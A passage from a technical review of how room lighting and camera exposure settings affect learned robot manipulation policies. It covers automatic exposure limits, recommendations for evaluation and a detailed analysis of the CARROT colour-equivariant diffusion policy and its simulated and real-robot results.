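Lowering the exposure setting from 120 to 80 ended all successes in two of the three tasks. If the setting is proportional to shutter time, that change removes a third of the light. Cowling's wrist camera lost slightly more than a third without a measurable effect, but the front view stayed normal in that case. Davies and colleagues suggest that the big-cube task was less affected because the cube's starting position varied so little that the policy could rely on the arm's pose.

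The exact limits are unreliable. None of the three tasks had its highest success rate at the training setting, and the tests took place at different times of day, so the room light varied as well. The paper gives the exposure settings in milliseconds, but they are more likely in the camera's own units, because a camera that delivers 30 frames per second cannot expose each frame for 170 milliseconds.

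Davies and colleagues also trained a policy on demonstrations recorded at settings from 50 to 160. It still never stacked the cups at 80, although that setting lies within the training range. Their own method had success rates of 62 to 93% on the cups at all ten settings. It trains on images with strongly altered colours and adds a depth map, which a pretrained network estimates from the same camera images. Since the method uses no extra sensor, the darker images must still have contained enough information to stack the cups. The ordinary diffusion policy probably failed on these images because their brightness was unfamiliar. In the darkest tests of Zhai and colleagues, by contrast, the images had lost most of their detail.

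Other real-robot results also suggest that Cowling's outcome depended on the cameras. Liu and colleagues kept the image processing constant, and average success fell to zero in low light. The images also darkened in a real-robot test of CARROT, a diffusion policy built to ignore global brightness changes.

#### Longer shutter times and automatic mode

Automatic exposure can blur moving objects when the light is very low. Zhai and colleagues lengthened the exposure time as they dimmed the room, which kept the images from going dark but blurred them whenever the arm moved. SmolVLA still scored 100% on the cup task with a 100-millisecond exposure, but its score fell to 40% at 300 milliseconds and to zero at one second. Cowling's cameras seem to have stayed well below these exposure times. However, both had a setting called dynamic frame rate switched on, which lets a camera take fewer frames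 per second so that it can expose each one for longer. This could have introduced blur in a darker room.

The humanoid tests in *LEGS* compared fixed and automatic camera settings without changing the room. The fixed settings were a 10-millisecond exposure and a white balance of 3000 kelvin. Policies trained on 200 simulated demonstrations succeeded in 23 of 60 attempts with the fixed settings and 18 of 60 in automatic mode, while those trained on 50 succeeded in 17 and 14 of 60. The combined difference, 40 in 120 against 32 in 120, could easily be due to chance. A small advantage for the fixed settings would be unsurprising, though, because the researchers had calibrated their simulated training images to those settings. They also warn that the resulting policy is sensitive to changes in lighting. Fixed settings are useful for testing a policy, but they may be a poor choice for a robot that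 has to work in changing light.

### What automatic exposure cannot correct

Changing the exposure multiplies the whole image's signal by one number, so it can undo a uniform dimming. The ratio between any two points stays the same until one of them clips.

Suppose a lamp at the side of a white mug makes its lit half ten times as bright as its shaded half. If the camera's exposure gives the lit half a signal of 0.8, the shaded half gets 0.08, and their pixel values are about 231 and 80. Tripling the exposure raises the shaded half to 134 but clips the lit half at 255. No exposure setting makes the mug look evenly lit or removes a cast shadow from the table. With glare on a metal part, the camera can either let the highlight clip or darken everything else to preserve it.

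White balance has a similar limit because it uses one factor per colour channel for the whole image. If a red spotlight covers half the table, neutralising that half gives the other half a blue-green tint.

Watanabe and colleagues left automatic exposure and white balance on throughout their real-robot tests and shone a coloured spotlight on the workspace. The robot had to put a red ball in a black bin, which did not require telling colours apart. SmolVLA's success rate fell from 67.5% to zero in 40 attempts, and π0.5's fell from 77.5% to 25%. These results are close to worst cases, because the researchers searched for damaging spotlight settings in simulation and then chose the one that did the most harm on the real robot. They did not separate the effects of colour, shadows and reflections.

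Versions of the two policies trained with colour jitter succeeded in 67.5% and 77.5% of attempts under the same spotlight, so the images still contained the information the robot needed. The cameras' automatic adjustments had not made the images similar enough to the training images for the unmodified policies. The side-lamp failures in the tests by Jin, Wang and colleagues are also consistent with the limits of exposure control.

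A camera's automatic exposure may not suit a neural network, even where exposure is the only problem. In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) photographed 20 printed pictures at five light levels and had image classifiers identify them. In one set-up, average accuracy was 53.9% with automatic exposure and 79.2% with the best of 27 manual settings for each picture and classifier. Part of that gap comes from choosing the best setting in hindsight, and the best single setting for all the pictures reached only 55.2%. Image classification is also an easier task than a robot policy's, since it does not require guiding an arm to within millimetres.

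### Testing the camera or the policy

Someone who wants to know whether a robot will work in a darker room should leave its cameras in their normal mode, because they are part of what is under test. Measuring how well the policy tolerates darker images requires a locked exposure. Cowling derives four recommendations from the experiment:

1. Report the camera settings along with the lux reading: exposure mode, gain, white balance, backlight compensation, autofocus, dynamic frame rate and the filter against mains flicker. Settings can reset without warning when someone reconnects a camera.
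2. Compare the brightness, saturation and white balance of each block of test images with the training recordings.
3. Keep the settings from training, even if they look wrong. The front camera's flicker filter was set for 60 Hz mains in a country with 50 Hz, but correcting it before the test would have introduced another difference from the training images.
4. To test the policy's own robustness, lock the exposure at the training setting and report having done so.

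For the second step, the best frame to compare is the first one of each attempt. In low light, attempts with brighter front images succeeded more often. Cowling doesn't attribute this to lighting, because average brightness over an attempt also depends on where the arm was and how long the attempt lasted.

The fourth step is difficult if the demonstrations were recorded with a camera in automatic mode, because there is no single training setting. A reasonable solution is to note the exposure the camera sets under the training light, lock it at that value and repeat the normal-light test with the exposure locked. White balance also has to be locked, or the camera will keep compensating for changes in colour.

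Cowling and Zhai et al. each changed the room light while using one camera mode, and *LEGS* compared two camera modes in the same room. A more complete experiment would test both automatic and locked exposure at two light levels. The difference between the two modes in low light would measure how much the camera contributes.

Alternating between light levels on the same day would also separate the effect of the light from the effect of the day. Kress-Gazit and colleagues give an example in which the evaluator did not know which of two policies was running, had not helped train them, and used an image overlay to put the objects back in the same places. An operator would notice that the lights are off, but a second person could score the attempts from the front camera's video, where Cowling's two conditions looked almost the same. With 40 attempts per condition, a test would detect a fall in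 success rate from 70% to 40% about 72% of the time, but a fall from 50% to 30% only 36% of the time.

The report should also describe the rest of the imaging set-up. On the original version of the picture benchmark that Yuan and colleagues examined, a method that selects exposures for the classifier scored 49.0% and automatic exposure scored 28.4%. But in their four new set-ups, which varied print size and camera zoom, automatic exposure scored slightly higher in all four.

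Ordinary recordings are of little use for comparing exposure methods, because each frame's exposure is already fixed. *Reproducible Evaluation of Camera Auto-Exposure Methods in the Field* (2025) solves this for mobile robots by recording scenes at several exposures and computing what the camera would have captured at any other, with an error below 1.78%. Similar recordings of a manipulation task could show how a policy's next movement changes with exposure before anyone runs the robot. They could not replace real attempts, because each movement changes the images that follow.

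## CARROT: a diffusion policy built to ignore global brightness changes

In Cowling's test, the cameras most likely compensated for the dark room before the policies received an image. CARROT moves this compensation into the policy. Yang, Wu and colleagues presented it in November 2026 in *Color Equivariant Representations Enable Illumination Robust Diffusion Policies*. Its image network needs no training on darkened images to give the same output when the whole image gets darker or brighter by certain fixed amounts. In simulated tests under new lighting, CARROT succeeded in 70.2% of attempts, compared with 40.9% for a plain diffusion policy.

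### Eight copies of every image

CARROT first converts each camera image to hue, saturation and lightness. Lightness is the midpoint between a pixel's highest and lowest colour values, from 0 for black to 1 for white. The network then makes eight copies of the image by adding 0, 0.25, 0.5 and so on up to 1.75 to the lightness of every pixel. Most of these sums exceed 1, and CARROT folds them back instead of clipping them to white, so 1.25 becomes 0.75 and 1.5 becomes 0.5. Copy $i$ of a pixel with lightness $L$ therefore has lightness

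$$L_i = F\!\left(L + \tfrac{i}{4}\right), \qquad i = 0, 1, \dots, 7$$

where $F(u) = u$ for $u$ between 0 and 1, $F(u) = 2 - u$ for $u$ between 1 and 2, and the pattern repeats every 2. Hue and saturation stay the same in all eight copies.

The folding comes from *A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which used it to classify and segment images. An earlier network of this type clipped the values instead, which loses information. Lowering an image's saturation by 0.75 and raising it again left an average error of 8.65 on the 255-step pixel scale with clipping, and almost none with folding.

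The copies then pass through a convolutional network. An ordinary convolution slides a small filter across the image with the same weights at every position, so if a mug moves to the left, the response to it moves to the left too. CARROT's filters also slide along the copies, which form a ring where copy 0 follows copy 7. The output for copy $a$ is

$$h_a = \sum_{r=0}^{7} w_{r-a} * f_r$$

where $f_r$ is the input from copy $r$, $*$ is the ordinary convolution across the image, and $w_{r-a}$ are weights that depend only on how far apart the two copies are on the ring. If every copy moves one place along the ring, every output moves one place too. This property is called equivariance. The network also rescales its values between layers, using averages over all eight copies, which don't depend on their order.

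After the last layer, CARROT keeps only the largest of the eight responses for each filter at each image position. It then turns each filter's responses into a keypoint, a single position in the image:

$$\kappa_k = \sum_p \frac{e^{m_k(p)/\tau}}{\sum_q e^{m_k(q)/\tau}}\;\nu(p)$$

The keypoint is a weighted average of positions. Here $m_k(p)$ is the largest response of filter $k$ at position $p$, $\nu(p)$ gives the coordinates of that position on a scale from −1 to 1, and $\tau$ sets how strongly the average favours the highest responses. This readout dates from *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (2015), and the plain diffusion policy also uses it. It suits manipulation because it keeps the location of a response, whereas ordinary average or maximum pooling keeps only its strength, as *Rethinking Implicit Spatial Representation in Visuomotor Policy Learning* (2026) explains.

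Each of the two cameras has its own network, which outputs 32 keypoints. The part of the policy that generates movements is unchanged and receives only these keypoints and the state of the arm, plus an instruction in some tests. If the keypoints don't change, neither does the distribution of movements. CARROT has about as many parameters as the plain policy, 278 million, because it uses fewer filters per layer. One pass takes 61 milliseconds, compared with 56 for the plain policy.

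### An even shift and a shadow

The table shows the lightness of three pixels in the eight copies.

| Original lightness | Copy 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

Each row is the row above moved one place to the right, with the last value carried round to the front. Darkening a pixel by 0.25 therefore moves its list by one place. If every pixel darkens by 0.25 and none falls below zero, all the lists move together:

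$$L'_i = F\!\left(L - \tfrac14 + \tfrac{i}{4}\right) = L_{i-1}$$

The new copy 1 is then identical to the old copy 0, the new copy 2 to the old copy 1, and so on. The network receives the same eight pictures in a different order, so the largest response at each position stays the same, and so do the keypoints.

A shadow moves only some of the lists. Suppose an object with lightness 0.5 lies on a table with lightness 0.75, and a shadow darkens the table beside it to 0.5. Before the shadow, object and table differed by 0.25 in all eight copies. Afterwards they have the same lightness in every copy, so an edge between them that depended on lightness disappears, and taking the maximum can't restore it. Most shadows don't make a surface match an object so exactly, but they still change the contrast between neighbouring surfaces, which reordering the copies can't undo.

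The exact guarantee covers few real images because the shift has to be a multiple of 0.25 and every pixel has to stay between 0 and 1. An image with both a black gripper and a white plate leaves no room for such a shift in either direction. To check the guarantee, Yang, Wu and colleagues had to compress the lightness of their test frames to between 0.25 and 0.75. On these frames, CARROT's keypoints stayed in place to numerical precision after a shift of 0.25, while the plain policy's keypoints moved. For shifts smaller than 0.25, CARROT's keypoints moved most at around 0.125.

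Dimming a lamp also differs from subtracting a constant, because it darkens bright surfaces more than dark ones. Under the common approximation for gamma encoding, halving the light multiplies every pixel value by about 0.73, so a surface with lightness 0.9 loses 0.24 and one with lightness 0.3 loses 0.08. *Designing Affine-Invariant Neural Networks for Photometric Corruption Robustness and Generalization* (Messaoudi, Rapilly and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that can be made invariant to both multiplying all intensities and adding a constant to them, which would fit a dimmed lamp better.

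For changes outside the guarantee, Yang, Wu and colleagues prove that the keypoints move at most in proportion to the distance between the new copies and the closest reordering of the old ones. They don't give the constant of proportionality, so the proof doesn't show how far the keypoints can move in practice.

### Simulated tests

The researchers trained a separate policy for each of 30 LIBERO tasks, ten each from the Goal, Object and Spatial suites, with 50 demonstrations per task. They repeated the training three times with different random seeds. CARROT and the plain policy used random cropping as their only augmentation.

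The researchers compared CARROT with three kinds of alternative. The first adds altered copies of the demonstrations to the training data. DP-Jitter makes the copies lighter or darker, DP-Planck makes them warmer or cooler, and DP-DeepAug distorts them with a deliberately damaged image-processing network. The second kind places a pretrained network that brightens dark photographs, either RetinexNet or Zero-DCE, in front of the finished plain policy. The third, Stem-OB, trains on images that have lost fine detail through added noise and receives ordinary images in the test.

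| Policy | Normal images | Evenly darkened | LIBERO-Plus lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diffusion policy | 87.3% | 44.3% | 40.9% |
| DP-Jitter | – | 55.1% | 51.3% |
| DP-Planck | – | 47.3% | 45.2% |
| DP-DeepAug | – | 55.3% | 48.9% |
| RetinexNet | 57.5% | 73.7% | 44.5% |
| Zero-DCE | 58.4% | 74.2% | 56.9% |
| Stem-OB | 86.6% | 53.2% | 47.4% |
| CARROT | 88.1% | 78.8% | 70.2% |

On normal images, CARROT did as well as the plain policy, so the added structure had no measurable cost.

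The darkening test subtracted 0.25 from the lightness of every pixel and clipped negative values to zero. CARROT kept 89% of its success rate, and the plain policy kept 51%. This test favours CARROT because the shift is exactly one step on its ring, so only the clipped pixels break the guarantee. A shift of 0.125 would have been harder for CARROT, though probably easier for the plain policy. The researchers measured how far the keypoints moved at that shift but not how often the robot succeeded.

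LIBERO-Plus lighting is a better test because Fei and colleagues edited the lamps in the scene, which also changes shading, shadows and colour. Each policy ran once in every lighting variant of its task, 868 in total. CARROT kept 80% of its success rate, compared with 47% for the plain policy. Its 29-point lead is far larger than the standard deviation between training runs, which was 3 to 4 points.

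The guarantee doesn't explain this result, because such changes don't correspond to any reordering of the copies. One possible reason for it is that CARROT takes the maximum separately at each image position. Where a shadow darkens a whole region fairly evenly, the features in the middle of that region may still be a reordering of the old ones. This could hold only approximately, because the filters respond to wide areas of the image.

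The drop from normal images to LIBERO-Plus may be slightly understated for all the policies. The LIBERO-Plus attempts started from object positions in the training demonstrations. For the normal and darkened images, the paper mentions both 50 separate test positions and 20 positions from the demonstrations. If those attempts used the 50 test positions, the LIBERO-Plus attempts had more familiar starting positions.

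#### How strong are the alternatives?

The two brightening networks did better on darkened images than on normal ones. They brighten even well-exposed images, and the plain policy that received their output had never trained on such images. Training the policy on brightened demonstrations might have removed much of the drop in performance on normal images, but the researchers didn't try this.

DP-Jitter is a weak version of brightness augmentation. Each demonstration received one random shift between −0.5 and 0.5, fixed for all its frames, so a policy trained on only 50 different shifts per task, whereas colour jitter normally draws a new value each time an image comes up in training. The researchers give no results on normal images for the three augmentation methods, so it is unknown whether these methods worsen performance on them.

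In a stronger comparison, limited to the Spatial suite, a plain network trained on all eight copies of every image scored 57.1% under LIBERO-Plus lighting. CARROT scored 71.7%, and the plain network trained without the copies scored 28.0%. Training on the copies took 3.2 times as long as training CARROT. However, the folding turns many of the copies into partial negatives, with light and dark areas swapped, so they are a poor substitute for realistic brightness changes.

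Another version applied ordinary filters to each copy separately and then took the maximum. It has the same exact guarantee as CARROT and scored 62.3%. The 9-point gap suggests that letting the filters combine information across copies helps, but with three training runs per version, the gap could be due to chance. Applying the maximum to a trained plain policy, without retraining, gave 42.1%.

#### More demonstrations under the same light

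The researchers also trained policies for the Spatial suite on 10, 20 and 50 demonstrations per task. Under LIBERO-Plus lighting, more demonstrations barely helped the plain policy, as one would expect, since they all have the same lighting. CARROT did better with 10 demonstrations than the plain policy or Stem-OB did with 50. On normal images, the three methods performed about equally at each number of demonstrations.

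#### One policy for ten tasks

In another test, a single policy was trained on all ten tasks of a suite and received the instruction as an encoded sentence. Under LIBERO-Plus lighting, the plain policy averaged 19.3%, Zero-DCE 51.0% and CARROT 63.9%. On the Object suite, the plain policy scored 7.4%, Zero-DCE 61.9% and CARROT 64.5%, with the last two too close to rank.

These results are harder to interpret than those for single tasks. CARROT trained on batches of 256 images at twice the usual learning rate, while the standard batch size for the other policies was 64. The researchers also report no success rates for these policies in normal light, so we don't know how much of the gap comes from lighting.

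The VLAs in Liang and colleagues' comparison did much better than CARROT on the LIBERO-Plus lighting tests, but most had extensive pretraining, while CARROT's image network started from random values. CARROT's results therefore show how much the design of the image network can help a small policy with little data, but not that large pretrained models need the same design.

### Keypoint drift

Yang, Wu and colleagues directly measured how much new light changed the output of the image network, because a success rate doesn't show whether the policy failed for that reason or another. They rendered the first frame of each of the 868 lighting variants twice, once under the new light and once under the original. The objects and the arm were in the same places in both renders, so any movement of the keypoints came from the lighting.

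| Policy | Keypoint drift | Success under LIBERO-Plus lighting |
|---|---|---|
| Plain diffusion policy | 0.215 | 40.9% |
| Stem-OB | 0.165 | 47.4% |
| RetinexNet | 0.120 | 44.5% |
| Zero-DCE | 0.107 | 56.9% |
| CARROT | 0.090 | 70.2% |

The drift in pixels is uncertain because the researchers describe the measure as an average distance, but their formula squares the distance. If the figures are unsquared distances, the plain policy's keypoints moved by about 12 pixels in an image 116 pixels wide, and CARROT's moved by about 5. If the figures are squared distances, the typical movements were about 27 and 17 pixels. CARROT drifted least either way, but its relative advantage is much smaller if the figures are squared.

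The readout helps explain why new light can move a keypoint so far. Suppose a filter responds only to a mug at −0.5 on the horizontal axis. If a new highlight at +0.5 then receives a fifth of the weight, the keypoint moves to −0.3, where there may be nothing. *Attentive Feature Aggregation* (2025) found that this readout performed slightly better than the alternative in familiar scenes but struggled in unfamiliar ones.

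The drift results support the view that CARROT succeeds more often because its image features change less. Drift is measured before the robot moves, so the results separate the effect of lighting from the randomness of rollouts. But they don't cover the moment of grasping, when the gripper casts a shadow on the object and a few pixels can determine the outcome.

Low drift does not guarantee success. With the same trained policy as the plain version, RetinexNet cut drift by almost half, but success rose by less than 4 points. Drift is measured between the original and relit frames after RetinexNet has processed both. If the processing moves the keypoints to the same wrong place in both frames, drift is small but the policy still receives wrong positions. RetinexNet's 57.5% success rate on normal images suggests that this happened.

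Under LIBERO-Plus lighting, CARROT's median drift was 0.076 for the third-person camera and 0.103 for the wrist camera. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the cameras have separate networks, but they don't support the suggestion by Fei and colleagues that the wrist view stays stable when the light changes.

### The breakdown by light factor

Yang, Wu and colleagues divided the LIBERO-Plus results by the attribute of the light that changed. These are the averages over the three suites:

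| Variants that change | Plain diffusion policy | DP-Jitter | RetinexNet | Zero-DCE | CARROT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 39.9% | 50.1% | 38.4% | 52.5% | 70.1% |
| Direction | 40.6% | 50.0% | 37.9% | 53.0% | 69.8% |
| Specular strength | 40.1% | 50.8% | 38.6% | 52.5% | 69.6% |
| Shadows | 39.9% | 50.0% | 37.3% | 52.8% | 69.1% |
| All variants | 40.9% | 51.3% | 44.5% | 56.9% | 70.2% |

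The plain policy's success rates for the four attributes are all between 39.9% and 40.6%. The researchers note that one variant may change several attributes at once. For example, a scene with a dimmer lamp in a new position and stronger highlights counts towards three rows. If most variants change several attributes, the rows contain largely the same attempts, and their success rates would be similar even if the policy were more sensitive to some attributes than others.

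The last row of the table suggests that many variants count in more than one row. Zero-DCE scored 56.9% over all variants but at most 53.0% in any single row, and RetinexNet's overall score is almost 6 points above its best row. If each variant belonged to exactly one row, the overall score would normally lie between the lowest and highest of the four row scores. A likely explanation is that variants with only one change are easier and count once, while harder ones with several changes count repeatedly. The breakdown may also leave out some easy variants.

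The results table has no separate row for light colour. LIBERO-Plus sets brightness and colour through the same three values, so the intensity row may include coloured lights. CARROT's scores in that row may be a copying error, because they match its overall scores exactly on all three suites, including the standard deviations, while every other method's intensity scores differ from its overall scores.

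The breakdown therefore doesn't show how the four attributes compare, such as whether a new direction is as harmful as a new intensity. It also doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that CARROT's advantage extends to each kind of change separately. Scores for variants that change only one attribute would be more informative, if there are enough such variants and the changes are similar in size.

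### A real robot with locked cameras

The real-robot test used a Franka FR3 arm with a third-person camera and a wrist camera. In the Fruit task, the robot had to put a cherry in a bowl. In Bean, it had to put a red beanbag in a tray and leave a blue one outside. In Eraser, it had to pick up an eraser and wipe a red marking off a whiteboard without removing a green one. Each policy learned from 40 demonstrations per task under the laboratory's overhead lights.

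For the test, the researchers replaced the overhead lights with two dimmer studio lamps, one on each side of the workspace. They recorded and tested only at night, which kept out daylight. They also switched off automatic exposure, gain and white balance, so the cameras, unlike Cowling's, could not compensate for the dimmer light. The shutter time was 2.6 milliseconds, the gain zero and the white balance 4600 kelvin throughout.

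The average lightness of the table area fell by 27% in the third-person image and 35% in the wrist image. By the usual gamma approximation, the third-person camera received about 50% of the original light and the wrist camera about 39%. This dimming is similar in size to RoboLight's intensity shift.

The comparison policies included DP3, which here received only the shape of the scene from a depth camera, and DP3-RGB, which also received the colour of each point. Each cell gives the success rate under normal light, then under reduced light, with ten attempts in each condition.

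| Policy | Fruit | Bean | Eraser | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diffusion policy | 0.9 / 0.2 | 0.9 / 0.3 | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.87 / 0.23 |
| Zero-DCE | 0.2 / 0.3 | 0.1 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.3 | 0.10 / 0.20 |
| Stem-OB | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.8 / 0.3 | 0.83 / 0.20 |
| DP3 | 1.0 / 0.9 | 0.3 / 0.4 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.53 / 0.53 |
| DP3-RGB | 0.9 / 0.6 | 0.9 / 0.3 | 0.9 / 0.4 | 0.90 / 0.43 |
| CARROT | 0.9 / 0.7 | 0.9 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.7 | 0.87 / 0.73 |

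Under reduced light, CARROT succeeded in 22 of 30 attempts and the plain policy in 7, a gap too large to be due to chance. CARROT's own drop from 26 successes to 22 is less certain, since the 95% interval runs from a small gain to a loss of about 33 percentage points. Individual tasks are even harder to compare because each had only ten attempts. For example, DP3 scored 0.9 on the Fruit task and CARROT scored 0.7, but this doesn't show that DP3 handles the task better.

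The procedure was more careful than in most of the real-robot tests above. The person who judged success didn't know which policy was running. Before each attempt, the researchers matched the objects to a reference image overlaid on the live camera view, so all policies started from the same positions. But they trained each policy only once per task, so some of the differences between policies may be due to chance in training.

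DP3's overall performance did not drop, because its depth measurements depend little on visible light. However, it could not tell the red beanbag from the blue one, so it did badly on both colour tasks even in normal light. Adding colour (DP3-RGB) fixed this in normal light but made the policy sensitive to lighting. In most of their failures on these tasks in reduced light, DP3 and DP3-RGB grasped a beanbag cleanly but chose the wrong one or moved it to the wrong marking.

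The other image policies failed differently. In the recordings the researchers describe, the arm usually moved towards the correct object but didn't secure it, then often continued the task with an empty gripper. RoboLight's stacking policy failed in a similar way. The researchers didn't count how often each kind of failure occurred, so these descriptions are only illustrative.

Stem-OB's drop to 0.20 contrasts with its original tests, where the policy kept high success rates on three of four real tasks after changes that included switching between cool and warm light (*Stem-OB*, 2024). Dimmer light from the sides is a different kind of change, and the two studies also used different tasks and cameras.

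The Franka test changed the light's intensity and direction at once, so it doesn't separate their effects. The plain policy may have failed because of the darker images, the new shadows or the combination. A second test with the overhead lights dimmed to the same level would have isolated the effect of intensity. The researchers also don't report the colour of the studio lamps, and with white balance locked, any tint would have remained in the images.

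CARROT's copies vary only in lightness, so the method has no built-in tolerance to coloured light. The design of Yang, Xu and colleagues also allows copies with shifted hue. But in tasks like Bean, if one of those shifts turned red into blue, taking the maximum over the copies would give the two beanbags nearly the same features, and the policy could no longer tell which one to pick up.

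## Whether and why lighting direction is harder than colour

CARROT's guarantee covers a brightness change that is uniform across the image, but not a shadow. This suggests that, more generally, a new light direction should reduce a policy's performance more than a new colour. There is a good optical argument for this, but the experiments only partly support it.

### What the experiments show

Two results support the rule:

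- In RoboLight, Jin, Yang and colleagues measured 10% success at cube stacking after the direction shift and 40% after the colour shift, with larger grasping errors after the direction shift.
- The policy that Jin, Wang and colleagues trained under white light completed 21 of 40 attempts in a dim room and none under a side lamp.

Several others count against it:

- The same white-light policy also completed no attempts under pure red, green or blue light.
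- Across RoboLight's three tasks, the colour shift lowered success most consistently.
- The plain diffusion policy of Yang, Wu and colleagues scored about 40% whichever attribute of the light changed, although those groups of tests overlap.
- Darkening every pixel equally cut that policy's success from 87.3% to 44.3%, without any change of direction.
- Current VLAs lose little to either kind of change at ordinary strength. The model in *RoboSeed* solved 94.9% of the LIBERO-Plus lighting variants, some of which move the lamp.

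Only RoboLight compares a mild colour shift with a direction shift on the same policy, and its gap of 8 successes against 2 in 20 attempts could be due to chance. For the white-light policy, the comparison is between a side lamp and dimming rather than a mild tint. The camera may have compensated for the dimming, as it most likely did in Cowling's test. No experiment made the colour and direction changes equally large.

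Changes in lighting direction seem harder than mild changes in lighting colour for small policies trained under one light, but this does not hold for saturated colours.

### A change that is the same everywhere

When all the light in a room dims or takes on a slight tint, the camera's signal in each colour channel changes by one factor:

$$I'_c(x) = m_c\,I_c(x)$$

The factor $m_c$ can differ between red, green and blue, but it is the same at every point $x$. Within each channel, the ratio between two neighbouring points therefore doesn't change, and every edge stays in place. Gamma encoding turns the factor into roughly $m_c^{1/2.2}$, which is still one number per channel.

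Dividing each colour channel by its own average removes a factor that scales the whole channel. Automatic exposure and white balance do something similar inside the camera. Colour jitter instead trains the policy on images scaled by many different factors. For example, one augmentation method that Yang, Wu and colleagues tested multiplies the red and blue channels by ratios from a table of 25 warm and cool lights and leaves green unchanged.

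Moving the lamp from direction $l$ to $l'$ gives a different factor at each point. In the notation of the earlier pixel equation, where $a$ is the ambient light, $d$ the lamp's light, $n$ the direction the surface faces and $v$ is 0 in a cast shadow, the factor is

$$k(x) = \frac{a + v'(x)\,d\,\max(0,\,n(x)\cdot l')}{a + v(x)\,d\,\max(0,\,n(x)\cdot l)}$$

When the light moves, each pixel's brightness changes by a factor that depends on the shape of the scene but not on its albedo, which cancels out. Undoing the change would require knowing the angle of every surface and the position of every shadow. Jin, Wang and colleagues have to estimate much of this before they can relight a recording.

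A real change of lamps usually combines both kinds of effect. Jin, Wang and colleagues give the example of switching off a lamp, which darkens the whole scene and alters the shadows that nearby objects cast on one another.

Yang, Wu and colleagues measure how far a change is from a uniform shift in lightness. They compare CARROT's eight copies of an image before and after the change, and calculate the share of the difference that remains after the best reordering of the copies. The share is 0 if a uniform shift explains the whole difference and 1 if reordering doesn't help at all. It was considerably higher for the LIBERO-Plus lighting changes than for the even darkening, but a tint also raises it, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of direction.

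### An illustration with a cube and two lamps

Suppose a grey cube 5 cm wide stands on a white table. A lamp shines on it first from the upper right (0.6, 0, 0.8) and then from the upper left (−0.6, 0, 0.8). The cube has an albedo of 0.5 and the table 0.8. The ambient light has an intensity of 0.2 and the lamp 1. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| Surface | Direct light, lamp on right | Direct light, lamp on left | Signal, lamp on right | Signal, lamp on left | Factor |
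|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open table | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Top of cube | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Right side of cube | 0.6 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Left side of cube | 0 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4 |
| Table just right of cube | 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| Table just left of cube | 0 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 5 |

The top of the cube keeps its brightness. The direct light on the right side falls from 0.6 to 0, leaving only ambient light. The shadow is $5 \times 0.6/0.8 = 3.75$ cm long and moves from the left of the cube to the right. Halving all the light would instead put 0.5 in every row of the last column.

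Seen from directly above, the image has the same average brightness under both lamps, so automatic exposure has nothing to correct.

Suppose a simple detector treats everything darker than the open table as part of the cube. Seen from above, the cube and its shadow form a dark region 8.75 cm long. The centre of this region is 1.875 cm to the left of the cube's true centre when the lamp is on the right, and 1.875 cm to the right when the lamp is on the left. Moving the lamp from one side to the other therefore shifts the estimated position of the cube by 3.75 cm, although the cube has not moved.

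A policy trained only with the lamp on the right could learn to grasp 1.875 cm to the right of the region's centre, which would be correct in every demonstration. With the lamp on the left, the same offset would put the gripper 3.75 cm to the right of the cube's centre, 1.25 cm beyond the cube's edge.

The keypoints in a diffusion policy can behave like this detector because each is a weighted average of positions. If a filter gave the shadow a fifth as much weight as the cube, its keypoint would still move about 1.1 cm between the two lamps. In RoboLight, the grasping error averaged 2.3 cm after a much milder shift in lighting direction, so errors of this size are realistic.

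A policy that merges the cube and its shadow in this way should miss towards the new shadow, and one that follows the cube's brightest side should miss towards the lamp.

### A correction exists, but the policy may not apply it

Although a whole-image change has a simple correction, the darkening test suggests that many ordinary policies don't apply it.

Diffusion policies do have some protection. The image network used by Yang, Wu and colleagues contains normalization layers, which rescale groups of features by their own average and spread. On its own, a single factor applied to the whole input would largely cancel out. But the policy first rescales its pixel values from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 1, and a pixel value $z$ multiplied by $m$ then becomes

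$$2mz - 1 = m(2z-1) + (m-1)$$

The last term adds a constant offset to the image. Filters respond to this offset differently, so a normalization layer that groups several filters can't remove it completely. Separate factors for red, green and blue don't cancel out either.

Uniform darkening leaves every edge in the same place, but a policy can still fail often under it. The plain policy succeeded in 50.3%, 50.8% and 31.8% of attempts on the Goal, Object and Spatial task suites after uniform darkening, and in 48.7%, 46.1% and 28.0% under the LIBERO-Plus lights. The two tests differ in strength, so these results don't show that the two kinds of change are equally hard.

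The remedies give mixed support to the argument. The two brightening networks each raised success by about 30 points after even darkening. Under the LIBERO-Plus lights, Zero-DCE raised it by only 16 points and RetinexNet by only 4, which fits the idea that uneven changes are harder to correct. However, training on lighter and darker copies helped about equally in both cases, by 11 points after even darkening and 10 under the LIBERO-Plus lights.

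Training with whole-image changes can sometimes protect a policy against a local change in the test. Colour jitter restored SmolVLA's success under Watanabe and colleagues' coloured spotlight, although scaling each colour channel by one factor across the whole image cannot undo such a spotlight. Jitter may have made the policy rely less on colour, so that it no longer needed a correction. Jitter did not restore the white-light policy's success under a side lamp. The results may differ because SmolVLA had far more pretraining, and because a patch of colour may disturb an object's outline less than a hard shadow does.

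### Where the argument fails

A pure red lamp affects the whole image evenly, but it can do as much harm as moving the lamp, because it leaves the green and blue channels empty and no later scaling can restore them.

Clipping also breaks the argument, because a pixel at 0 or 255 no longer has a known ratio to its neighbour.

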